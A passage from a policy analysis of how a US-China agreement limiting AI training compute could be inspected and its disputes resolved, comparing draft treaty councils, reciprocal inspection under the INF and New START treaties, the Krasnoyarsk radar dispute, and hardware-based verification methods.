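After finding a violation, the council can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, to be used only after measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans, except in an emergency. Under the Convention, by contrast, the Conference of all members can suspend a violator's rights or recommend collective measures. Scher and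 colleagues mistakenly attribute the power to recommend sanctions to the Convention's council.

A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website. It replaces the council of two with a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. The table compares both versions with the Convention.

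| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft with a council of two | Website draft with a council of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 elected governments | United States and China at first | Five permanent and ten elected members |
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | Needs consensus | Needs a majority |
| Choice of inspectors | Director-General selects the team | Accuser and accused must both approve | Accuser and accused must both approve |
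| Time to answer a direct question | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Timing of a challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice before arrival | Access within 24 hours of the council's call | Access within 24 hours of the agency's call |

### Is a council of rivals neutral?

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspection on the Convention's, but they reversed its most important rule. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas their draft requires every council member to agree. If A and B are the United States and China, A raises its concern on Monday, B replies by Saturday that the site serves users, and B then votes against the inspection, leaving the parties deadlocked in under a week.

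A's remaining option is self-help. The draft lets a party with credible evidence of a violation take Protective Actions without first getting the council's permission. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Because B can block the inspection, there may be no ruling. A would then have to either accept B's word or escalate based on power readings.

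They argue that the draft doesn't depend on a neutral council. They want decision-making to reflect the United States' and China's lead in AI, and they think a small council can adapt faster. Each country runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility, where inspectors initially have continuing physical access. A site as large as B's would normally have inspectors inside long before A became suspicious. The council's veto would therefore matter most for hidden sites and for disagreements over what the inspectors had seen.

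This is a reasonable answer for declared data centres, but it doesn't make the council a neutral judge between its two members. The Convention keeps the parties to a dispute out of the vote, which in a council of two would leave nobody to vote. One possible fix is to reverse the rule, so that an inspection goes ahead unless both members object. Each rival could then obtain an inspection of the other without involving an outsider.

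A third country would face a different problem. The United States and China could agree to inspect it without giving it a vote, so the council would consist of two of its competitors, and both might have an interest in keeping its AI industry small.

The council of 15 comes closer to neutrality. B would have one vote and no veto, and A would need eight votes if every member voted. But under the website draft, B could still reject the inspectors, so the parties could deadlock over who inspects instead of whether to inspect. The agency must keep lists of inspectors the parties have approved, but the draft has no provision for a party that refuses to approve anyone.

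### A network that raises the alarm

A third design is meant to remove the need for an accuser. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW. Their proposal came out of a two-day research sprint organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. It draws on the centre's database of 33 arms control treaties, in which multilateral agreements used institutional inspectors far more often than bilateral ones.

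The first of its three layers is a global monitoring network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with information that companies volunteer. The second is site visits, prompted by an anomaly in the data, a government's request or, for the largest facilities, a routine schedule. The third is a challenge right with automatic triggers, so that an unusual pattern of computing could start an inspection without any government having to accuse another.

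In the case of A and B, full power day and night might be such a pattern, but it would also occur at innocent sites. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network watches 1,000 data centres and two of them are breaking the cap. An alarm that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 52 inspections, and fewer than one in 25 of the flagged sites would be guilty. That many inspections would be expensive, but being inspected would be less of an insult because most inspected sites would turn out to be compliant.

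Automatic triggers also move part of the dispute earlier. A and B would have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and each would want a definition that spared its own data centres. But they could settle the definition before either knew which of them would be flagged, as with the choice of an appointing authority. The data would still be a weakness, since B's government could influence what its power companies report.

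### A right that states hesitate to use

Critics of the Convention's model can point out that a right to demand inspections achieves little if governments are afraid to use it. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. The likely reasons are that the accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, risk an embarrassing result and expect the accused state to retaliate with a request of its own. These reasons apply even more strongly when the suspect is itself a great power.

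Supporters can reply that the right to request a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if it is never used, because governments know inspectors could arrive within a day or two. But a lack of requests could also mean that governments are too cautious to ask. The better reply is to make challenge inspections less necessary through random visits, automatic triggers and permanent monitoring of large sites, so that an AI agreement doesn't repeat the Convention's weakest feature by relying mainly on one rival formally accusing another.

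### Rejecting inspectors by name

A government can accept an inspectorate in principle and then weaken it by refusing particular inspectors. Iran did this in 2023 to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. The tactic is effective because the state can still allow inspections while rejecting the people who know its facilities best, leaving the agency to send less experienced replacements.

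Rejecting inspectors would do more damage under an AI agreement, because few people are qualified to inspect. Both MIRI-related drafts give the accused party a say over every member of the team. B could reject everyone who had worked on large models by arguing, plausibly, that they might pass secrets to their former employers.

A permanent body can limit this better than a body set up for one dispute. It can ask governments to approve a long list of inspectors years in advance, when nobody knows which of them will visit which site. The agreement could treat silence as approval after a fixed period and cap the number of names each party may strike out. If B's objections left too few inspectors, an outside appointing authority could fill the places. Reports could also list the inspectors B had rejected, as the Convention's reports do when a state refuses an observer. B could still refuse to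 let the inspectors in, but it would have to do so openly.

### Hiring people who can read a training log

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but even the lowest engineer salary in their estimate is almost four times the highest inspector salary. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years of service.

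Higher pay could solve part of this problem. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying the same number $1 million a year each would cost $100 million annually. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 100,000 chips in B's data centre might cost around $3 billion at that rate. The inspectors' annual pay would be about 3% of that. Not every inspector would need to be a leading researcher, because checking serial numbers and power meters takes more ordinary skills.

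Even with higher pay, many inspectors would hope to return to companies in A or B, which would give them a reason not to offend a future employer. A long ban on returning would weaken that incentive but also reduce the number of applicants. Short terms would keep inspectors' knowledge current, but more people who understand a rival's systems would go back to industry.

The inspectorate's rules could also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Under the Convention, a technical change to most of the annexes can take about a year even if no government objects. The rules for challenge inspections are even harder to change, because one vote against an amendment defeats it. MIRI's draft lets the Director-General change computing limits at once when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council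 approves it. With the United States and China as the only members, either could let it lapse.

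## The case for rivals inspecting each other without a neutral

A permanent inspectorate has to find staff whom both A and B will accept. Reciprocal inspection avoids that search because A and B each send their own officials to inspect the other, and neither has to present its officials as impartial.

The bias of inspectors from a rival state is an advantage because it gives them a stronger reason to look for violations. If an inspector from state A misses a hidden training run in state B, A is left exposed to B, while an international civil servant who misses it risks only some embarrassment. A's government will also believe its own inspectors when they report finding nothing, but it might doubt the same report from an outsider. That trust matters because an agreement lasts only while each side thinks the other is keeping it.

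The same bias weakens an accusation. If A's inspectors report a violation, B can say that the inspectors were looking for one, and other governments may not know whom to believe. Reciprocal inspection is therefore more useful for reassuring a rival than for proving a violation.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) applies this idea to AI in a plan called Whole-Lab Inspection. The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies and data centres. The plan doesn't specify the companies or the number of inspectors each would host.

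Inspectors could read a company's internal messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips are doing, but not change them. They could also walk through the buildings, examine equipment and question employees. No team could read all of the records, so inspectors might use AI agents to search them for possible violations. AI Frontiers suggests using either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. Using the company's own agents seems unwise, because B's software would then help determine what A's inspectors noticed.

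Little of this requires new technology. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of the jobs that run on their chips. With those logs, A's inspectors could probably tell within a day whether B's data centre was serving users or training one large model. To find undeclared sites, the two governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use.

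AI Frontiers accepts that rivals would see a great deal under the plan, which does not use managed access to shield trade secrets. It argues that they can get most of this information anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. This argument is only partly convincing, because theft is slow and incomplete. A company can also close a leak it discovers, but it could not shut out an inspector with a legal right to read everything. Nor does the argument do much to reassure a company whose machines hold customers' data or military work.

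The plan also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between inspectors and hosts, though its rules would lead to them. For example, it might allow training that makes a model safer but not much more capable. A's inspectors could conclude that a training run had made the model much more capable, while B's engineers called it safety work. Both sides would have the same logs, and nobody would have the authority to decide.

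If a host government refused or revoked access, AI Frontiers would rely on deterrence. The other side could restrict chip exports, sabotage suppliers or attack training runs through the network, for instance by corrupting the data. It would have no formal step between complaining to the host and sabotaging it. Arms control treaties usually provide a joint commission for that step.

### Who inspects under arms control treaties

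Bilateral treaties have relied overwhelmingly on reciprocal inspection. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted 99 verification mechanisms in the Uppsala database of arms control agreements. A mechanism is a single provision for checking compliance, so one treaty can contain several. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In multilateral agreements, the share was 53%. Bodies created by the treaty carried out 26% of the mechanisms, and existing outside bodies carried out 21%.

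Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database and also report 99 mechanisms, but they list 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues list 31 agreements. Neither team explains the difference. It does not affect the shares, because both teams calculated them from the number of mechanisms, and their percentages imply the same counts.

The number of parties explains part of the pattern. Two states that inspect each other need two teams, one in each direction, but 20 states would need 380. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend an inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty partly for this reason. An agreement between only the United States and China would not have this problem.

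These counts show what governments chose, but not whether those choices worked. The 61 choices are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia negotiated many of the bilateral agreements and could reuse earlier provisions. The preference for reciprocal inspection may therefore partly reflect the habits of those two governments.

Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which are requested on suspicion, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. They conclude that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. That is plausible, but 13 cases is a small sample, and challenge inspections were concentrated in multilateral treaties, which use institutions more often anyway.

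Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification rules. The score gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to the inspectors' independence. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I with about 59 points, New START with 57 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with 54. They attribute these scores to political symmetry, meaning both sides had the same reason and ability to demand strict checks. But they scored only the rules as written, and a treaty with a high score can still collapse.

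They also doubt that such access would carry over to AI. They think deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to introduce and justify than reporting duties, which conflicts with the position in AI Frontiers.

### At the factory gate

The INF Treaty shows how much rivals can settle without a judge. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the *INF Treaty Text* (1987), each side could make 20 inspections a year at listed sites for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. Neither side had to make an accusation or get a third party's approval before an inspection.

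Each side could also watch one factory continuously. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe 30 American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspection protocol in the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* required all vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile to leave through one gate, where inspectors could weigh and measure them. If inspectors found a covered object large enough to be a banned missile, the host had to show that it was something else.

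Similarly, some types of missile canister counted as complete missiles unless their owner proved "to the satisfaction of the other Party" that they contained no such missiles. The rule let the suspicious side decide, but each government knew that the other could be equally strict. An AI agreement could also treat, for example, any job that used more than half of a site's chips for three days as a training run unless B satisfied A that it was not.

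The rules for inspection reports limited the room for argument. Within two hours of most inspections, the team leader had to hand over a factual report in English and Russian. The host could add comments, and the team leader and one of the host's escorts both signed the report. The two sides were to clear up factual ambiguities "when possible", but the protocol named nobody to settle those they could not.

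AI Frontiers cites American and Russian inspectors counting warheads by hand as a precedent for reading work logs in AI companies. The INF rules support a narrower plan, which is to count chips in declared data centres. The rules excluded production plants from the yearly inspections and exempted research and development launch sites from any inspection. At Votkinsk, the Americans checked what left the plant but did not read what engineers wrote to each other. AI laboratories are more like the sites that the two governments kept closed.

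### What joint commissions can settle

The INF Treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, where American and Soviet officials met at either side's request to resolve compliance questions and agree on improvements to the treaty. The treaty gave the commission no voting rule, deadline or outside member, so a question stayed open until both governments agreed on an answer.

This worked well for practical matters. By the end of 1989 the commission had produced a detailed agreement on notices, inspection equipment, and the housing and transport of inspectors. Both sides needed these arrangements for their own teams, and they had begun inspecting under provisional rules while they negotiated.

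New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, had a similar body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission. A February 2012 agreement (U.S. Department of Defense, 2012) governed demonstrations of equipment for reading the data that missiles transmit in flight. It referred any "ambiguities and unresolved questions" from a demonstration to the commission, but provided no further step if the commission failed to resolve them.

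Accusations were much harder to handle. From 2013 the United States complained that Russia had broken the INF Treaty with a new missile, later identified as the 9M729, and Russia denied it. Washington called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission for November 2016, the commission's first since 2003 according to Tabirian (2016), *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*. Both sides raised complaints and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

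A neutral fact-finder might have helped in this case. The main question was how far the missile could fly, and experts could have investigated that by examining the missile and its test records. The United States did not publicly release the missile's Russian name until late 2017, perhaps to protect its sources. It could have given more detail to a neutral body in confidence. But Russia would still have had to produce the missile, and it could easily have refused.

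Reciprocity could not help either. INF inspections had ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, so neither side had inspectors on the other's territory who could be expelled. An AI agreement that relied on reciprocity would need inspection rights that lasted as long as its limits.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The longest test of a joint commission began under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars can warn of an attack but can also guide weapons that shoot missiles down. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward.

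In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The American representative on the ABM Treaty's joint commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty, according to a leaked government study described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

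The commission had no power to rule on the question, and the Reagan administration had shown little interest in using it. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, writes that the commission's role was heavily downplayed from 1981 to 1985, and that public allegations of Soviet cheating made useful talks there harder. Its failure to settle the question is therefore weaker evidence against joint commissions than it seems.

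Soviet officials privately knew that the American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar had merit. In a note of 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Eleven months later, in *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) discussed what to seek in exchange for giving it up. They wanted Washington to mothball its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which they said broke the same treaty. The United States said it was only modernising existing radars there. As a last resort, the Soviet officials would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They advised keeping the other American accusations off the agenda of the coming summit and leaving them to the joint commission,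 which suggests that they did not fear the commission.

The Soviet Union also let Americans visit disputed radars, but the visits did not settle the disputes. In September 1987, three members of Congress toured the Krasnoyarsk radar for almost four hours with a physicist and an engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*. That December, American inspectors photographed radars near Moscow and at Gomel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The following August, in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States still called the Gomel radars illegal and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. It added that no new treaty on strategic arms was possible while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and that it might declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending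 a treaty.

In September 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that the radar would come down without conditions. On 23 October, more than six years after the radar's discovery, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said Soviet leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth, and he implied that the military had misled them. This can only be part of the explanation, because Shevardnadze himself had signed the November 1987 proposals. Demolition began in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

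An arbitration panel could have answered the legal question years earlier. Both sides knew where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the panel would only have had to decide whether the radar's claimed purpose made it legal. A ruling would also have let Moscow comply without admitting a violation beforehand. One ambassador, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, said Krasnoyarsk had become a matter of "face", with each side determined not to give in.

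But a panel might also have ruled against the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales, which gave Washington a reason to avoid one. Washington could also offer a strategic arms agreement, which Moscow wanted more than it wanted the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling Krasnoyarsk would open the way to that agreement and give Moscow the right to demand a clear answer about the American radars. Washington's pressure seems to have worked, though perhaps only because Gorbachev was already changing Soviet foreign policy.

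The United States could wait because large radars take years to build, and the Soviet Union never finished this one or switched it on. Withholding a future treaty would be too slow to stop B's 29-day training run, though it might still persuade B to give up the resulting model.

### How New START inspections stopped

New START is an example of what happens when one side withdraws access. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but inspections never resumed.

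In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, and it did not reopen them. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions gave the United States an unfair advantage by preventing Russian inspectors from traveling there. It then postponed a meeting of the joint commission planned for that November. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and linked the decision to Western support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States responded in kind over the following months, withholding data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas.

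A neutral could have helped in 2022, when Russia complained that its inspectors could not get visas and flights. A mediator could have checked the complaint within weeks, and a third country might have arranged the travel. If Russia had still refused inspections, its complaint would have looked like an excuse. By February 2023 a neutral had little left to establish, because Russia openly said it was suspending New START. A panel might have declared the suspension unlawful, but it could not have made Russia admit American inspectors to its missile bases while the two governments were at odds over the war in Ukraine.

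New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*, with no successor ready. Its limits, inspection rights and joint commission ended with it, leaving each country to monitor the other's weapons mainly by satellite and other means of its own. Wan and colleagues cite the failed renewal as a reminder that neither such agreements nor the political conditions behind them can be expected to last.

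### The threat to withdraw the same access

When rivals A and B inspect each other, each has a penalty it can impose by itself. If B shuts out A's inspectors, A can shut out B's the next day, without a vote, a hearing or proof of a violation. An arbitration panel can order B to admit inspectors, and a council can condemn B for refusing, but neither can take away the inspection access that B uses every day.

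The threat works only if B values its access to A's laboratories more than whatever it wants to hide. It may do so if it fears that A will build something dangerous in secret. If B is behind A technically, it would also lose a chance to learn from A's engineers. But the same imbalance gives A a reason to reject the arrangement from the start. The missile treaties largely avoided this problem because each side already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and counting the other's weapons would reveal little that could help it overtake them.

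Stationing A's inspectors permanently in B's data centre has a further advantage over occasional visits, because B would have to expel or deceive them before it could start a forbidden run. An expulsion would alert A at once, perhaps four weeks before the run reached the cap. A would not know what B was doing, but it would know when to start worrying, which it could not learn from power readings alone.

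The threat is much less useful in a dispute over what the inspectors found. Suppose A's inspectors call a run a violation and B calls it safety work. If A expels B's inspectors in protest, B will expel A's, and A will be unable to watch the run just when it most needs to. Each government may then assume that the other is racing ahead. A and B could reduce this danger by setting a deadline for their joint commission to reach a decision, after which a neutral designator would add a deciding member. Each side would keep its own inspectors, and the new member would rule only on the question the two governments had failed to settle.

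## The case for technical proof that leaves less to judge

When A's inspectors and B's engineers read the same log differently, each government believes its own people. Supporters of technical proof would replace part of that reading with equipment. A and B would design a measuring system together, test it, and accept it before either had accused the other. In a later dispute, they would already agree on how to find the answer, so they wouldn't need a trusted person to confirm, for example, that a site had stayed below the cap.

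Agreeing beforehand on technical proof has the same logic as naming an appointing authority in advance, and it eases some problems that arbitrators and inspectors leave open. Like managed access, equipment that reveals only whether B complied would leave B with fewer innocent reasons to refuse. It can also run all year, whereas A might wait 130 days for a panel. Nuclear arms control already relied to a modest degree on agreed measurements. Simple measurements, such as those taken with a tape measure, leave little to argue about. On-site inspections of nuclear weapons mostly involved these, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

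Writers in both countries have defended this approach as a substitute for political trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. The Chinese government suspects that safety tests built around American models serve American companies, while the US government is little reassured by Chinese pledges that outsiders cannot check. Dong wants Chinese and American scientists to develop checks together, including tamper-evident records of what a model did and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights.

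Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that neither country will slow down if it suspects the other of continuing in secret. She therefore proposes that they agree on warning signs of catastrophe, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development must slow or pause when those signs appear. She thinks verification can't be perfect, but only has to make cheating detectable and unattractive enough that compliance is the better choice.

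David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks even this is out of reach. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right today about limits on what happens inside data centres, but whether that will still be true in five years depends on the methods below.

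### A data centre that belongs to both sides

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center". A and B would build, maintain and guard it together, and use it only to run checks on data that neither is allowed to see.

The checks depend on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a large body of data. Any change to the data changes the string, and in practice nobody can recover the data from the string.

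While B's chips run, equipment at the site produces commitments to the code, the data and the model's weights. A receives these commitments, which are strings that reveal nothing by themselves. B later sends the committed data, encrypted, to the joint data centre, where computers recalculate the strings. If the new strings match the originals, B has supplied the same data it committed to. The computers then test whether the work complied with the agreement, and A can add tests that it keeps secret from B. Only the results leave the data centre, such as a finding that the largest run took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and was therefore legal.

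Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a set of security features that some leading AI chips already have. It lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and learn only the result. The other uses new devices that would sit in the network connecting the chips and produce commitments to all the traffic. A and B could install both and compare the answers.

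Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so the two governments would have to trust the manufacturer. Network devices can be simpler, and the governments could make them together in an older chip factory, but Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale are still unknown.

Both versions require A and B to inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. A's people would still enter B's data centre, but they would examine the equipment and not the work it does, which B may find easier to accept. The location of the joint data centre affects what happens if one side leaves the agreement. If it were in a third country, both sides would also have to trust the host government.

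### How much B would have to account for

A and B can use a joint data centre to check the work that B declares. A also wants to know that B did nothing else, which is harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting. B keeps a register of what its chips did, A verifies the register, and B then shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

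In the example, B's site can complete about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, or 12.6 times the cap. B must therefore account for just over 92% of the year's capacity before the remainder is too small for a run at the cap. If B has ten such sites and can train one model across all of them, the share rises to more than 99%. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become practical, so it is safer to plan for the stricter figure.

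The register is B's own statement, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A could check the register by rerunning the declared jobs. Rerunning all of them would take as much computing as B used the first time, but a random sample may be enough. If 5% of the entries are false, rerunning 60 chosen at random will find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. The reruns would have to happen on computers that both sides trust with B's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

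No device in a declared data centre can detect an undeclared data centre. To find those, A would still depend on satellites, informants and records of chip sales.

Drafters can reduce what the equipment has to prove. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and may conduct them only under monitoring. An undeclared run would be a breach whatever its purpose, so nobody would have to decide whether it was safety work.

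### How ready the methods are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification. Each layer is designed to verify compliance by itself, so the others can compensate if one fails. Three layers use hardware and three rely on people. The table adds the joint data centre and physical inspection.

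| Method | What it would contribute | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A trustworthy record of what each chip ran | Some are common already, but current chips may not withstand a determined state |
| Network taps | A comparison of the data passing between chips with the declared work | Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough for such devices, while Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems |
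| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing to set against declared jobs | Technical problems remain, and the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or false declarations | In use, but hard for third countries to check |
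| Joint data centre | Tests on private data | Still a design |
| Physical inspection | A count of chips, with cameras to show that none leave | Possible at once if the host grants access |

Most of the methods that are ready depend on people, and these leave the most to judge. A whistleblower's report is one person's claim, and B can attack that person's motives. The hardware would leave less to judge, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of work, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

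Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They rate detection of computing emergencies only a "maybe" by then. Their forecast warrants some caution because it depends on political will and on devices that engineers have yet to test against a hostile state. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each contributed to two of the three reports, so the reports' broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

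A newer paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which matters if the two governments are to accept the same equipment. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, oversight includes inspectors and whistleblowers, proof includes commitments and repeated jobs, and infrastructure includes network taps or a joint data centre. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

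Support for that research may be growing. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

### A green light and a red light

Nuclear disarmament offers the closest test of inspection that must protect a secret. An inspector who checks that a state is dismantling a warhead must not learn how the warhead works, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons to learn this. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began studying the problem together in 2007. They held three exercises between 2008 and 2010, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012).

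They also built a device called an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compares the reading with the type of material the host has declared. A green light means the declared material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the measurements. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) considered joint design essential, because otherwise neither side could trust the light. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any part of the unit before use and then take the original apart.

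The device had its first field test in Norway in June 2009, and both prototypes worked. Britain and Norway swapped roles to avoid spreading nuclear secrets, so Norway played a nuclear power called Torland and British inspectors played a state without nuclear weapons. Over several days the inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt. The host's staff took every measurement under the inspectors' supervision, and the host reviewed the inspectors' notes.

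This showed that the device could work, but not that a suspicious government would trust its light. The inspectors could not bring their own instruments into the dismantling facility, and the exercise skipped confirming that the host's equipment was genuine. The inspectors also came from the country that knew the most about warheads.

Norway played the inspector at a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. One of its team's tasks was to plan how to use the device, though the team did not use it during the visit. The hosts had orders to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They gave the team no building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that the Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not develop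 a suitable plan for the measurements. Ambiguous wording from the hosts also caused misunderstandings about what the building was for.

An inspector who isn't allowed to see the secret therefore needs to know more about everything around it. A green light proves little to someone who doesn't know what else is in the room or where the container has been. Likewise, A would believe a message from the joint data centre that a run was below the cap only if A knew that the equipment covered every chip at B's site. The British and Norwegian teams concluded that a cooperative host helps a great deal, but that only agreed and unambiguous procedures protect an inspection if the host's attitude changes. The United Kingdom and Norway are allies, whereas A and B would be rivals, so A and B should expect uncooperative hosts from the beginning.

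More encouragingly, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, helped to develop the instrument throughout, and the two countries never discussed sensitive weapons information. The instrument was tested on real samples in Scotland in 2012 and on reference samples in 2014, and by 2015 it could tell in a laboratory whether plutonium was weapons grade. By analogy, engineers from countries with no leading AI company could help to build and run the equipment for A and B, which would widen the small pool of acceptable neutrals.

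*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of concept that counts neutrons only within chosen energy ranges and never records the full measurement. It consists of separate analogue components, which may be easier for two governments that distrust each other to check than a processor running software. But such devices are still at the research stage nearly two decades after the British and Norwegian work began, and a warhead is far simpler than a data centre.

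### Two false alarms a month

As with the proposed global monitoring network, even good equipment would raise more false alarms than real ones. To illustrate with invented error rates, if a system checked 200 data centres once a month and wrongly flagged 1% of compliant sites each time, it would raise about 24 false alarms a year from 2,400 checks. If one real violation occurred that year and the system had a 90% chance of catching it, the expected total would be 24.9 alarms, of which 0.9, or under 4%, would be real.

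A still learns something from an alarm, because it raises the odds of a violation at that site about 90-fold. But for half of the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 2,700 compliant sites.

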